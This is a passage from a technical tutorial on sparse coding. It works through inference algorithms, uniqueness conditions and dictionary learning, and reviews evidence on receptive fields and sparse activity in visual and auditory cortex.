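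By Bayes's rule, the probability of a code given the input is proportional to the product of these two expressions. The most probable code minimises the negative logarithm of the product, which is $\|x - Da\|^2/2\sigma^2 + \theta\|a\|_1$. Multiplying by $\sigma^2$ gives $E(a)$, with $\lambda = \sigma^2\theta$. So $\lambda$ should be large if the inputs are noisy or the values are typically small. For example, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 would suit a noise variance of 0.1 and values that average 1 in absolute size.

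If the values followed a bell curve instead of a Laplacian, the penalty would be a sum of squares, and with no noise the most probable code for $(1.2, 1.6)$ would be $(0.6, 0.8, 1)$, which has all three units active. The code would also be a linear function of the input, so doubling the input would double the code, and adding two inputs would add their codes. With the Laplacian, the code isn't linear because, as *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set (1997)* explains, the basis vectors partly duplicate each other and sparsifying uses only those that a given input needs.

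I would be cautious about the probabilistic interpretation of the L1 penalty. Values drawn from its Laplacian prior are almost never exactly zero, so the model itself wouldn't generate codes with many exact zeros.

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, add that such distributions demonstrably disagree with the statistics of real images in the cases where the resulting algorithms work best. They attribute the success to the fact that the images have sparse codes in a suitable dictionary. The derivation shows what the objective assumes, but good results are weak evidence that those assumptions hold.

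### What related methods assume

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. Lewicki and Olshausen describe it as assuming Gaussian data and fitting basis vectors at right angles to each other. Independent component analysis (ICA) drops both assumptions and looks for basis vectors whose values are statistically independent. Standard PCA and ICA do not model noise separately or allow more basis vectors than input dimensions. If two-dimensional inputs are sparse mixtures of $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, each method can return only two vectors, so it misses at least one of the three.

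K-means, a clustering method, is a form of vector quantisation in which exactly one unit is active and its value is always 1. With the three basis vectors as prototypes, $(1.2, 1.6)$ gets the same code as $(0.6, 0.8)$ despite being twice as strong, so its residual has length 1. Sparse coding lets the values vary and lets several units be active at once. In *K-SVD*, Aharon, Elad and colleagues describe a dictionary as a set of prototypes that combine to form each signal.

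Compressed sensing uses the same equations for a different purpose. The code $a$ is the signal an engineer wants to recover, and $x$ is a short list of measurements of it. The engineer chooses $D$, often at random, so that recovery works. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, distinguishes this from the LASSO, a statistical method that selects a few relevant variables from many candidates. The LASSO minimises the same $E(a)$ as sparse coding, with outcomes in place of the input and candidate variables in place of the basis vectors. In sparse coding, the dictionary has to fit the data, so we cannot choose one just to make recovery easy.

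### Exact search and matching pursuit

The most direct way to find the sparsest code is to try every set of one unit, then every set of two, and so on until some set rebuilds the input. With 200 units, there are 2,535,650,040 sets of five to try for each input. Bruckstein and colleagues cite a proof that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The problem is still easy for some dictionaries. If the basis vectors are all at right angles, for example, keeping the largest dot products gives the best code of any chosen size.

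Matching pursuit builds the code one unit at a time. The residual starts as the whole input. At each step the algorithm

1. takes the dot product of the residual with every basis vector,
2. chooses the vector $d_j$ whose dot product has the largest absolute value,
3. adds that dot product to the unit's value, and subtracts the matching multiple of $d_j$ from the residual.

For $(1.2, 1.6)$ the dot products are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The algorithm chooses $d_3$, gives it the value 2, and stops because nothing of the input is left. It doesn't shrink the value, because it has no L1 penalty. Five steps with 200 basis vectors take 1,000 dot products, while the exact search has to try billions of sets.

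Plain matching pursuit may pick the same vector more than once. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this by recomputing the values of all the chosen units by least squares after each choice. The residual is then at right angles to every chosen vector, so the algorithm never picks one twice and finishes in at most $n$ steps. Statisticians have used the same procedure since at least the 1960s under the name forward stepwise regression.

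The unit that looks best at one step can turn out to be a mistake, but neither version removes a unit after choosing it. Bruckstein and colleagues point to inputs that have a short code but for which the orthogonal version returns a code with $n$ active units.

### Iterative soft thresholding

The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) minimises $E(a)$ itself. It starts with every unit at zero and repeats the update

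$$a \leftarrow S_{\eta\lambda}\!\left(a + \eta D^\top(x - Da)\right)$$

Here $D^\top(x - Da)$ lists the dot products between the basis vectors and the residual. Adding a multiple of it to the code raises the units that would help reconstruct the missing part of the input, and soft thresholding then applies the penalty. The step size $\eta$ must be small enough to avoid overshooting. A safe choice is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$, which measures how strongly the dictionary can amplify a code. In the example this eigenvalue is 2, so $\eta = 0.5$ and the threshold at each step is 0.05. For the input $(1.2, 1.6)$, the updates are as follows.

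| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.750 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.745 | 0.960 |
| 50 | 0.248 | 0.364 | 1.440 |
| 92 | 0 | 0.028 | 1.860 |
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 1.889 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1.900 |

One step is enough to bring the reconstruction to $(1.12, 1.51)$, close to the input. Almost all the remaining steps go into moving weight from $d_1$ and $d_2$ to $d_3$. This barely changes the reconstruction, so only the small saving in L1 drives it, at 0.01 per step for unit 3. A dictionary with similar vectors makes for slow inference in this way, even when the answer is clear. (Sparse autoencoders avoid the repeated updates by training an encoder to produce the code in one pass.)

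ISTA needs only multiplications by $D$ and $D^\top$, so it suits very large problems, where Bruckstein and colleagues consider orthogonal matching pursuit impractical. Their version of ISTA searches for the best step size at each update.

### The locally competitive algorithm

A network of simple units can do the same job. In the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which Rozell and colleagues introduced, each unit has an internal state $u_j$, comparable to the voltage across a neuron's membrane, and the states change over time according to

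$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = D^\top x - u - (D^\top D - I)\,a, \qquad a = S_\lambda(u)$$

The constant $\tau$ sets the speed. The term $D^\top x$ is the drive from the input, and $-u$ makes each state decay when nothing sustains it. The last term makes the units compete. An active unit $i$ inhibits unit $j$ by its own value times the dot product of $d_i$ and $d_j$, so it strongly inhibits units with similar basis vectors and has no effect on units whose basis vectors are at right angles to its own. Subtracting the identity matrix $I$ stops a unit from inhibiting itself. If the dot product is negative, unit $i$ excites unit $j$ instead, as *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* (Zhu and Rozell, 2013) notes. Units below the threshold have a value of zero and so have no effect on the others.

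For $(1.2, 1.6)$ the three units receive drives of 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The network settles when unit 3 has the state 2 and therefore the value 1.9. Its inhibition leaves unit 1 with $1.2 - 0.6 \times 1.9 = 0.06$ and unit 2 with $1.6 - 0.8 \times 1.9 = 0.08$. Both are below the threshold of 0.1, so the code is $(0, 0, 1.9)$ again. Similarly, in Zhu and Rozell's simulated network, a unit that responds to a picture of a short bar stops responding when the bar grows, because units with longer basis vectors now describe the bar better and suppress the first unit.

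Any resting state of the network minimises $E(a)$. At rest, $u - a$ equals $D^\top(x - Da)$. Soft thresholding makes that difference exactly $\lambda$ in size for an active unit and at most $\lambda$ for an inactive one, which is the condition for a minimum. Proving that the network always comes to rest is harder, because soft thresholding is flat between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ and the standard proof does not apply. Balavoine, Romberg and Rozell (2012) analysed convergence in *Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation*, and Zhu and Rozell describe the guarantees as strong. But *Sparse Coding by Spiking Neural Networks* (2017) reports major gaps in the proofs of two papers by Rozell and co-workers, which leaves those claims in doubt.

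*WARP-LCA* (2024) reports that the locally competitive algorithm (LCA) still needs hundreds of iterations and has substantial trouble with local optima. The local optima arise in variants that use other thresholds to penalise L0 more directly. The L1 objective is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Researchers still work on LCA because each unit needs only its own state and signals from the units it overlaps with, which suits chips modelled on networks of neurons. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) uses LCA as a test workload for one such chip, with small basis patterns that slide across an image.

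### An input that gets the wrong code

All these methods handle $(1.2, 1.6)$ correctly. The input $(1, 1)$, the sum of $d_1$ and $d_2$, is harder because no single basis vector can rebuild it, but every pair can.

| Pair used | Code | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ and $d_2$ | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| $d_1$ and $d_3$ | (0.25, 0, 1.25) | 2 | 1.5 |
| $d_2$ and $d_3$ | (0, −0.33, 1.67) | 2 | 2 |

The L0 penalty is the same for each pair, and the L1 penalty is lowest for $d_1$ and $d_3$, which is the wrong pair. With $\lambda = 0.1$, ISTA and the LCA shrink this code to $(0.1875, 0, 1.1875)$. Each active value falls by 0.0625 instead of 0.1 because the two active vectors overlap and share the reduction. In the LCA, unit 2 receives a drive of 1, but unit 3 inhibits it by $0.8 \times 1.1875 = 0.95$. The remaining 0.05 is below the threshold of 0.1, so unit 2 is silent even though $d_2$ supplied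 half of the input.

Raising $\lambda$ makes the code sparser but not more accurate. Between 0.4 and 1.4, only $d_3$ remains active, although it was not used to construct the input. Above 1.4, every unit is off.

Matching pursuit goes wrong at its first step. The dot products are 1, 1 and 1.4, so it chooses $d_3$ with the value 1.4. The residual is $(0.16, -0.12)$, and the next two steps remove it by adding $0.16d_1$ and $-0.12d_2$. The final code, $(0.16, -0.12, 1.4)$, has three active units for an input made from two vectors. The orthogonal version adjusts the value of $d_3$ after it chooses $d_1$, which gives $(0.25, 0, 1.25)$. This code uses the same wrong pair of vectors as L1.

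Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, gives a condition that explains the failure. Suppose we approximate each unused basis vector by a weighted sum of the vectors that truly make up the input. If the absolute values of the weights add up to less than 1 for every unused vector, both orthogonal matching pursuit and L1 minimisation with exact reconstruction find the true code. Here the unused vector is $d_3 = 0.6d_1 + 0.8d_2$, so the weights add up to 1.4. One unit of $d_3$ can therefore replace 1.4 units of the others, which lowers the L1 norm.

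The condition covers the worst case, so violating it does not always cause an error. The input $(1, -1) = d_1 - d_2$ uses the same two vectors with one sign reversed. Here the direction of $d_3$ does not help represent the input, and both methods find the right code.

### When a code is unique

No algorithm can tell from the input alone which pair of basis vectors produced $(1, 1)$, because three codes tie for the sparsest. In general, two different codes, each with at most $k$ active units, can rebuild the same input only if some set of at most $2k$ basis vectors is linearly dependent, meaning that a weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, gives zero. This is because the difference between the two codes has at most $2k$ nonzero values, and the dictionary maps that difference to zero.

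The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its basis vectors that are linearly dependent. If a code has $k$ nonzero coefficients and $k$ is less than half the spark, no other code for the same input has $k$ or fewer. The three-vector dictionary has a spark of 3, because no two of its vectors are parallel but $0.6d_1 + 0.8d_2 - d_3 = 0$, so only codes with $k = 1$ are guaranteed to be unique in this way.

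Computing the spark of a large dictionary means searching through sets of vectors again. The coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute dot product between two different basis vectors of length 1, is much easier to find, and it gives a bound on the spark. Suppose that $p$ basis vectors are dependent, and take the one with the largest weight. The others must cancel it exactly. None has a larger weight, and each lies along it by at most $\mu$, so $p - 1$ of them can cancel it only if $(p - 1)\mu$ is at least 1. The spark is therefore at least $1 + 1/\mu$, and a code is unique if

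$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

Donoho and Elad (2003) studied this question for general dictionaries in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*. Bruckstein and colleagues prove that the same inequality also guarantees that orthogonal matching pursuit and L1 minimisation find the code.

In the example the coherence is 0.8, the dot product of $d_2$ and $d_3$. The bound is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 1.25) = 1.125$, so it guarantees only codes with one active unit. A better choice of vectors wouldn't help. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives a lower limit on coherence, which for $m$ vectors in $n$ dimensions is

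$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m - n}{n(m - 1)}}$$

For three vectors in two dimensions the limit is 0.5 and the bound on $k$ rises only to 1.5.

Coherence also determines how much noise can disturb a code. Suppose that the true code satisfies the bound and rebuilds the input to within a distance $\delta$. Bruckstein and colleagues show that the sparsest code within the same distance can differ from the true one by at most

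$$\frac{2\delta}{\sqrt{1 - \mu(2k - 1)}}$$

With $\mu = 0.8$ and $k = 1$ this is about $4.5\delta$, compared with $2\delta$ if the vectors were all at right angles. An error of 0.1 in the input could become an error of 0.45 in the code.

The coherence bound is often far too pessimistic because it depends only on the most similar pair of vectors. If two vectors in a dictionary of thousands have a dot product of 0.99, the bound drops to 1.005 for every input, including those that use neither vector. Tropp's cumulative coherence adds up a vector's dot products with its most similar neighbours, which gives a better bound when most vectors have few close neighbours.

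### Beyond the worst case

Bruckstein and colleagues tested how far recovery extends beyond the guarantee. They made a random dictionary of 200 vectors in 100 dimensions, generated inputs from random sparse codes, and ran orthogonal matching pursuit and L1 minimisation 100 times for each number of active units. The coherence was 0.424, so the bound covered only codes with one active unit. Both methods recovered the true code with up to 26. The spark of such a dictionary is 101, so codes with up to 50 active units are unique, but the methods start to miss them above 26. With added noise, both did well up to about 15 active units.

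Orthogonal matching pursuit did slightly better than L1 in the noiseless test, but this depended on the values in the codes, which followed a bell curve. The advantage disappears if every nonzero value is 1 or −1, because no unit then stands out as the first to pick. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) also reports that L0 and L1 agree over a much wider range than coherence bounds guarantee.

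Compressed sensing has a theory for this typical behaviour. If the entries of $D$ are random, the number of dimensions needed to recover a code is of the order of

$$n \sim k\log(m/k)$$

Intuitively, the formula has this form because recovering the code means identifying which $k$ of the $m$ units are active, and the logarithm of the number of possible sets is roughly $k\log(m/k)$. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to $k$ but only logarithmically with the dictionary size $m$.

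For Gaussian dictionaries with $m$ much larger than $n$, Bruckstein and colleagues give a more precise threshold for L1 minimisation, $n \approx 2k\log(m/n)$ with natural logarithms. With 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 basis vectors, this threshold allows about 109 active units, whereas the coherence bound can guarantee recovery of at most 16 for any dictionary of that size. In large problems, L1 minimisation almost always succeeds just below the threshold and almost always fails just above it.

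A related guarantee covers every sparse code instead of typical ones. It requires the dictionary to have the restricted isometry property, meaning that the length of $Da$ is within a fixed percentage of the length of $a$ for every code with few active units. If that percentage is 41% for all codes with up to $2k$ active units, L1 minimisation finds every code with up to $k$, and noise causes only moderate errors. The three-vector dictionary fails this condition even for $k = 1$, because the code $(0, 1, -1)$ has length 1.41 but $d_2 - d_3$ has length 0.63, a loss of 55%. The coherence bound still guarantees recovery for $k = 1$, so a dictionary can fail the condition and still give the right codes.

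A dictionary that fits real data tends to contain similar vectors, so random dictionaries are a poor guide to the ones sparse coding uses. When Lewicki and Olshausen fitted a dictionary to photographs and doubled the number of basis vectors, the extra vectors sampled position, orientation and scale more finely. Finer sampling makes neighbouring vectors more alike, which raises the coherence. Some of the ambiguity this causes is harmless, since replacing one edge with an almost identical one hardly changes the description of a patch. It matters more when each unit is supposed to represent a separate cause, as with $(1, 1)$, where the code includes a cause that was absent and omits one that was present.

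## Learning basis vectors from images, and the comparison with the brain

Sparse coding normally learns its dictionary from the inputs it has to represent. A good dictionary gives a low $E$ on average over many inputs, so learning has to find both the basis vectors and a code for every input. Each depends on the other, but it is easy to improve one while the other stays fixed. Dictionary learning therefore repeats two steps:

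1. Keep $D$ fixed and find the code $a$ of each input in a batch, for example with ISTA.
2. Keep the codes fixed and change $D$ to reduce the remaining error.

The simplest way to do the second step is to change each basis vector $d_j$ by

$$\Delta d_j = \eta\,\big\langle a_j\,(x - Da)\big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean the average over the batch and $\eta$ is a small step size. Each basis vector moves towards the residuals of the inputs that activated its unit. Inputs that left the unit off have no effect on it.

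Suppose the dictionary has a single basis vector, $(1, 0)$, the input is $(3, 4)$, and the penalty is small enough to ignore. The unit's value is 3 and the residual is $(0, 4)$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the update adds $(0, 0.12)$ to the basis vector, and rescaling the result to length 1 gives $(0.993, 0.119)$. On the next pass, the unit's value is 3.46 and the length of the residual has fallen from 4 to 3.61. More passes turn the vector toward $(0.6, 0.8)$, where the value is 5 and the residual is zero.

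Without rescaling, the basis vectors would keep growing while the values shrank, which would lower the L1 penalty without making the codes any sparser. Some researchers reset every vector to length 1 after each update, while others slowly adjust the lengths so that all units have the same variance.

The alternation can settle on a dictionary that isn't the best one, because $E$ is convex in the codes alone and in the dictionary alone but not in both together. In its second step, K-SVD (Aharon, Elad and colleagues) instead updates one basis vector at a time, along with the nonzero values of its unit, and finds the best pair with a matrix factorisation called the singular value decomposition. Online dictionary learning updates the dictionary after each small batch instead of after a pass through all the data, which makes it practical for very large collections.

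### Olshausen and Field's experiment

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, applied this procedure to photographs to explain the receptive fields of simple cells. Simple cells are neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each one responds to a particular arrangement of light and dark, called its receptive field. These receptive fields are localised (they cover a small part of the scene), oriented (they prefer edges or bars at a certain angle) and bandpass (they prefer detail within a limited range of sizes). Several researchers had trained learning algorithms on natural images to try to get similar patterns, but none had produced a full set with all three properties.

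Olshausen and Field used ten pictures of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. Natural images vary most at low spatial frequencies (coarse changes in brightness), so the squared error would mostly reflect those. They therefore whitened the pictures, filtering them to strengthen finer detail, and removed the very finest detail, which contains sampling artefacts. They then cut out patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so $n = 256$, and trained $m = 192$ basis vectors from random starting values. That is fewer vectors than pixels, although the filter had also removed some of the 256 dimensions.

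Their main penalty was the sum of $\log(1 + a_j^2)$, with each value first divided by a scaling constant. For the same sum of squares, this penalty is lower when activity is concentrated in fewer units. Two units with a value of 1 have a total penalty of 1.39, while one unit with a value of 1.41 has a penalty of 1.10. Like a squared penalty, it does not produce exact zeros. The L1 penalty and a third function, $-e^{-a_j^2}$, gave similar results. They updated the dictionary after every 100 patches, and it became stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

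They first tested the method on three sets of artificial images with known components. The components were single pixels in the first set and gratings, patterns of parallel stripes that cover the whole patch, in the second. The third set used Gabor functions, short stretches of stripes that fade out towards the edges. These overlapped, so they were not at right angles to each other as vectors. The method recovered the components each time. Its recovery of full-width gratings shows that it does not return small edges whatever the data, which matters for interpreting the results on photographs.

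Almost all of the basis vectors learned from photographs were localised, oriented and bandpass. The exceptions were a few low-frequency patterns that extended over a wider area. Together the vectors covered the range of positions, orientations and scales, much as wavelets do in image compression.

The basis vectors resembled simple cells closely but not exactly. On average, they responded to a frequency range of 1.1 octaves, while simple cells respond to about 1.5 (an octave is a doubling of frequency). They were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice for simple cells. Because the units compete during inference, a unit's response to light isn't identical to its basis vector. Olshausen and Field therefore also mapped the units' responses with single spots of light, as a physiologist would, and found receptive fields very similar in form to the basis vectors.

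Learning also made the code sparser, raising the kurtosis of the values from 7 with random basis vectors to 20 after training. The entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a value, fell from 4.6 to 4.0, while the reconstruction error was 10% of the variance of the images. Olshausen and Field wanted low entropy because of an argument by Barlow. If a code preserves the information in an image, the joint entropy of all its units is fixed. The separate entropies of the units add up to at least this amount, and the excess measures how much the units duplicate each other. Lowering this sum therefore makes the units more independent, as long as the code still preserves the information.

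### Why principal components miss edges

PCA also finds basis vectors in data, but it does not find edges in photographs. Olshausen and Field computed all 64 principal components of 8-by-8 patches. The components extended over the whole patch, and the vast majority did not resemble any known receptive field in the cortex. A few of the first components seemed oriented, but only because they combined a small number of low frequencies.

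They confirmed this by scrambling the phases of the images, which determine where the stripes of each frequency fall. The scrambled images were noise with no edges but had the same amount of each frequency as before, and PCA gave components that looked identical to those from the original images. PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, which depend on how much of each frequency an image contains and not on the phases. An edge exists because the phases of many frequencies line up at one place, so PCA cannot detect it.

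*Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), a workshop paper by Olshausen and Field, illustrates the same limit of pairwise statistics with a picture of squiggly lines. They measured how every pair of pixels up to 8 pixels apart varied together, then generated a new image with the same pairwise statistics, which had no lines. When they matched the joint statistics of 3 by 3 pixel blocks, the generated image did contain lines. Any two points lie on a line, so detecting one takes at least three points.

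The contrast is easier to picture with colour, which has only three dimensions. The eye measures colour with three types of cone cell, which are most sensitive to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths. Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, simulated cone responses to more than 200 million pixels from 503 natural images. PCA gave one axis for overall brightness, one that contrasts S with L and M, and one that contrasts L with M. These axes match the signals that the retina sends to the brain, but not red, green, blue and yellow, the four hues that people tend to describe as pure.

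PCA could not distinguish between the axes once they had been rescaled so that the data varied equally in every direction. But the data were far from a bell curve. Kurtosis was −0.6 along the brightness axis, 4.3 along the S axis and 27 along the L–M axis. The two colour axes had high values because strongly saturated colours, though rare, are more common than a bell curve would predict. Sparse coding places its basis vectors along such heavy-tailed directions. With six basis vectors and no negative values allowed, the model learned directions that match red, green, blue, yellow, black and white.

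This match depends on the number of basis vectors, which the researchers chose. With four, the model learned red, yellow-green, and versions of black and white that lean towards blue. With five, it added a separate blue, and green appeared only with the sixth. The result therefore shows that natural colours have structure that fits the four hues, but it is weaker evidence that the brain uses exactly these six directions.

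### What the resemblance to visual cortex proves

Olshausen and Field showed that two goals, accurate reconstruction and sparseness, are sufficient to produce patterns like simple-cell receptive fields from natural images. They did not show that these goals are necessary, and they expected other goals, such as statistical independence, to give similar results. *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (2025) lists several alternatives. Predictive coding, in which a model learns to predict its input, also produces receptive fields that resemble biological ones. The paper builds on a theory that uses no training data and derives idealised receptive fields mathematically. Its framework is meant to complement sparse coding, but if several theories predict similar shapes, we cannot tell from the shapes alone which theory is right.

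The receptive fields of simple cells include small spots with no orientation and long edge detectors, as well as Gabor-like patterns. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) reports that the original model did not match this variety perfectly, but that a later version, which limits the number of active units (L0) instead of their total activity, did match it.

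They also doubted that a brain could carry out the learning rule. To change the connection between a pixel and a unit, the rule needs the residual at that pixel, which depends on the activity and connections of every other unit. A synapse probably has access only to the activity of the two neurons it joins. Olshausen and Field had pointed out that a network could feed its reconstruction back to the input and compute the residual there, so the objection applies to networks without such feedback.

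Zylberberg and colleagues' SAILnet avoids the problem by using only local learning rules in a network of spiking neurons. Inhibition grows between neurons that tend to fire together, each neuron adjusts its threshold to reach a target firing rate, and the connections from the image follow a version of Hebbian learning. They trained 1,536 neurons on 16-by-16 patches, six neurons per pixel, and the neurons learned spots, Gabor-like patterns and long edges. When they fitted Gabor functions to these shapes and to macaque recordings, the model covered the range of the real cells, but only 116 of the 250 macaque receptive fields gave a usable fit.

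Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, avoided this selection by comparing the pictures of receptive fields directly. For each of the 250 macaque fields, they shifted, rotated and resized every model field to find the best match. They then repeated this with the other 249 macaque fields as candidates, to show how good a match to expect from real cells. The model fields matched slightly worse than the real ones, and the difference was statistically significant. This is strong evidence that sparse coding can predict the shapes of simple-cell receptive fields, but the comparison does not measure how many neurons are active at once.

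### How sparse cortical activity is

Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded 61 neurons in V1 of two awake macaques. They showed the animals movies that imitated what a neuron's receptive field would receive as the eyes move around a natural scene. The movies were one to four times as wide as the receptive field. They measured each neuron's sparseness with the score for graded responses given earlier, expressed as a percentage, and also measured the kurtosis of all the neurons' pooled responses.

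| Width of the movie relative to the receptive field | Mean sparseness of single neurons | Kurtosis of pooled responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 52% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 61% | 8.7 |
| 4 | 62% | 10.2 |

Wider movies also made the neurons' responses less alike. Among the significant changes in firing, reductions outnumbered increases by about 4.5 to 1. These results fit sparse coding well, since a larger image activates more units, which then compete to represent it. It is less clear whether one neuron inhibits another directly, as in the locally competitive algorithm. *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices* (Sachdev, Krause and Mazer, 2012) describes two studies that recorded from inside V1 neurons. One attributed the reduced firing to more inhibition, and the other to a decrease in both excitation and inhibition.

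As a control, Vinje and Gallant showed 22 of the neurons random sequences of gratings and found about the same sparseness as with the natural movies. Sparse responses may therefore come from the neurons' preference for oriented patterns in general, rather than from a code that matches natural scenes.

Recordings of this type may also miss quiet neurons, because researchers usually find a neuron by detecting its spikes. In *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008) reduced this bias by pressing a glass pipette against each cell, finding it by contact instead of by its spikes. They played tones, frequency sweeps, noise and natural sounds to awake rats. At any moment, fewer than 5% of neurons responded strongly, defined as an increase of more than 20 spikes per second, or one extra spike in a 50-millisecond window. Half of the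 neurons did not respond detectably to any sound played during their recording.

Firing rates also differed greatly between neurons, even before a sound began, and about 16% of the neurons produced half of all the spikes. Such differences can make activity look sparse when the same neurons are highly active all the time, which Lehky and colleagues call pseudosparseness. Their 12 data sets cover seven areas of the macaque cortex. In V1 of one monkey, the correlation between the population's responses to different stimuli averaged 0.78, both for gratings and for natural images. The neurons' average responses to gratings and to natural images had a correlation of 0.99, so almost the same neurons fired most for both. Their simulations suggest that pseudosparseness comes mainly from differences in spontaneous activity between neurons.

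This is a serious objection to using population kurtosis as evidence for sparse coding, but a high correlation doesn't mean that the neurons carry little information about the stimulus. Subtracting each neuron's average response would bring the average correlation to about zero in any recording, because each neuron's remaining responses add up to zero over the stimuli. The index therefore mainly measures lasting differences between neurons, and the changes in each neuron's response around its average could still distinguish the stimuli.

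Lehky and colleagues also found that kurtosis depends strongly on how many neurons a study records. For natural images, kurtosis was 3.0 with 66 neurons and −0.6 with 10, because a small sample rarely includes the few very active neurons. Two studies with different sample sizes can therefore report different levels of sparseness for the same cortex.

Imaging can record far more neurons at once. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* used recordings of 1,225 neurons in one macaque and 982 in another, with 2,250 images, and found that only about 0.5% of neurons responded strongly to a typical image. A decoder trained to identify the image from all the responses was right 54% of the time for the first animal and 38% for the second, compared with a chance rate of 0.04%. With only the strongest 0.5% of responses, it was right 28% and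 21% of the time, and it needed the strongest 30% to 40% to come close to its full accuracy. By this measure, the strongest 0.5% of responses carry about half of the decodable information, but the weaker responses also matter, and a count of strongly active neurons leaves them out.

The result may not hold for the whole depth of the cortex, because the imaging covered only an upper layer. *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity* (2025) describes earlier recordings in which activity was sparser in upper layers than in deep ones. It also reports the same pattern in a model trained to predict its next input. So sparse activity can arise from goals other than sparse coding, as edge-shaped receptive fields can.

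Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, estimated how selective individual neurons are over far more images than an animal could ever see. They recorded 453 V1 neurons from two macaques, trained neural networks to predict each neuron's responses, and simulated the responses of the 443 well-predicted neurons to 1.2 million images. The neurons ranged continuously from cells that responded to very few images to cells whose firing changed for most of them, rather than falling into separate sparse and non-sparse groups. To check the simulations, they compared the sparseness of the predicted responses with that of real responses to 75 test images. The correlation was 0.54, which supports the overall pattern but leaves considerable uncertainty about individual cells.

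Many of the less sparse neurons fired steadily at rest, more for one kind of feature and less for another. Karantzas and colleagues saw no consistent relationship between the features that excited a neuron and those that suppressed it. Standard sparse coding doesn't predict this. Its units can also respond in two directions, by taking positive or negative values, but a negative value stands for the same pattern with light and dark reversed.

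Estimates of sparseness in the visual cortex still vary widely. *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime* (2026) suggests that differences in recording techniques, measures and tasks may explain this, but notes a consensus that only a fraction of the available neurons represents any given stimulus.

### Whether activity grows sparser with experience

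A single measurement of sparseness is hard to interpret, because sparse coding doesn't specify how sparse the cortex should be. In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, Berkes, White and Fiser (2009) therefore tested whether cortical activity becomes sparser as an animal gains visual experience, which they expected if the cortex learns to represent scenes sparsely. They first confirmed that activity in a sparse coding model with 48 units becomes sparser as the model is trained on patches of natural images.

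They then recorded from V1 in 15 ferrets, ranging in age from eye opening, about 30 days after birth, to adulthood. Each animal watched scenes from a movie for 25 minutes in total while 16 electrodes recorded its neurons. Sparseness fell with age on all three measures. The correlation with age was −0.65 for lifetime sparseness, −0.75 for population sparseness and −0.79 for the fraction of inactive neurons. The neurons also became more dependent on each other with age.

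Their second test used isoflurane, an anaesthetic thought to disrupt connections within the cortex while leaving the signal from the eyes mostly intact. If those connections carry the competition that makes a code sparse, the drug should make activity less sparse. Weakening the connections between units in the model did make its activity less sparse. But in three adult rats, all three measures of sparseness rose as the dose increased. The test assumes that isoflurane acts mainly on these connections, and the sample was small. The result also suggests that studies of anaesthetised animals overstate how sparse activity is in the waking cortex. *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons* (2020), for example, imaged cells in mouse V1 under anaesthesia.

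Zylberberg and DeWeese replied to the ferret result by showing that sparse coding models can become less sparse as they learn. The final sparseness of SAILnet depends mainly on its target firing rate, but its initial sparseness depends on the starting thresholds and inhibition. When the network started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, its neurons rarely fired, and sparseness fell during training. When it started with low thresholds and weak inhibition, sparseness rose. Both versions ended up similarly sparse and learned receptive fields that matched the macaque data equally well. For the comparison with the ferrets, Zylberberg and DeWeese summed the activity of groups of 8 model neurons, because each ferret electrode had picked up several cells at once.

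They found the same in Olshausen and Field's original program when they changed only the initial length of the basis vectors. Sparseness rose when the vectors started long and fell when they started short. This is again because the penalty favours units with long vectors. With the L1 penalty and $\lambda = 0.1$, a single unit with a vector of length 1 turns on when the input extends more than 0.1 along it, but if the vector has length 0.1, the input has to extend more than 1. Short vectors therefore leave most units off, and more units turn on as the vectors grow to their final length.

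This reply shows that falling sparseness does not rule out sparse coding. It doesn't show that the ferret cortex starts out sparser than its target, as the explanation requires, and Zylberberg and DeWeese chose the starting conditions that gave the matching trend. They also accept that two of Berkes and colleagues' findings are still difficult to explain with sparse coding, the increase in dependence between neurons and the effect of anaesthesia. SAILnet's inhibition is designed to reduce correlations between neurons, so dependence should fall rather than grow.

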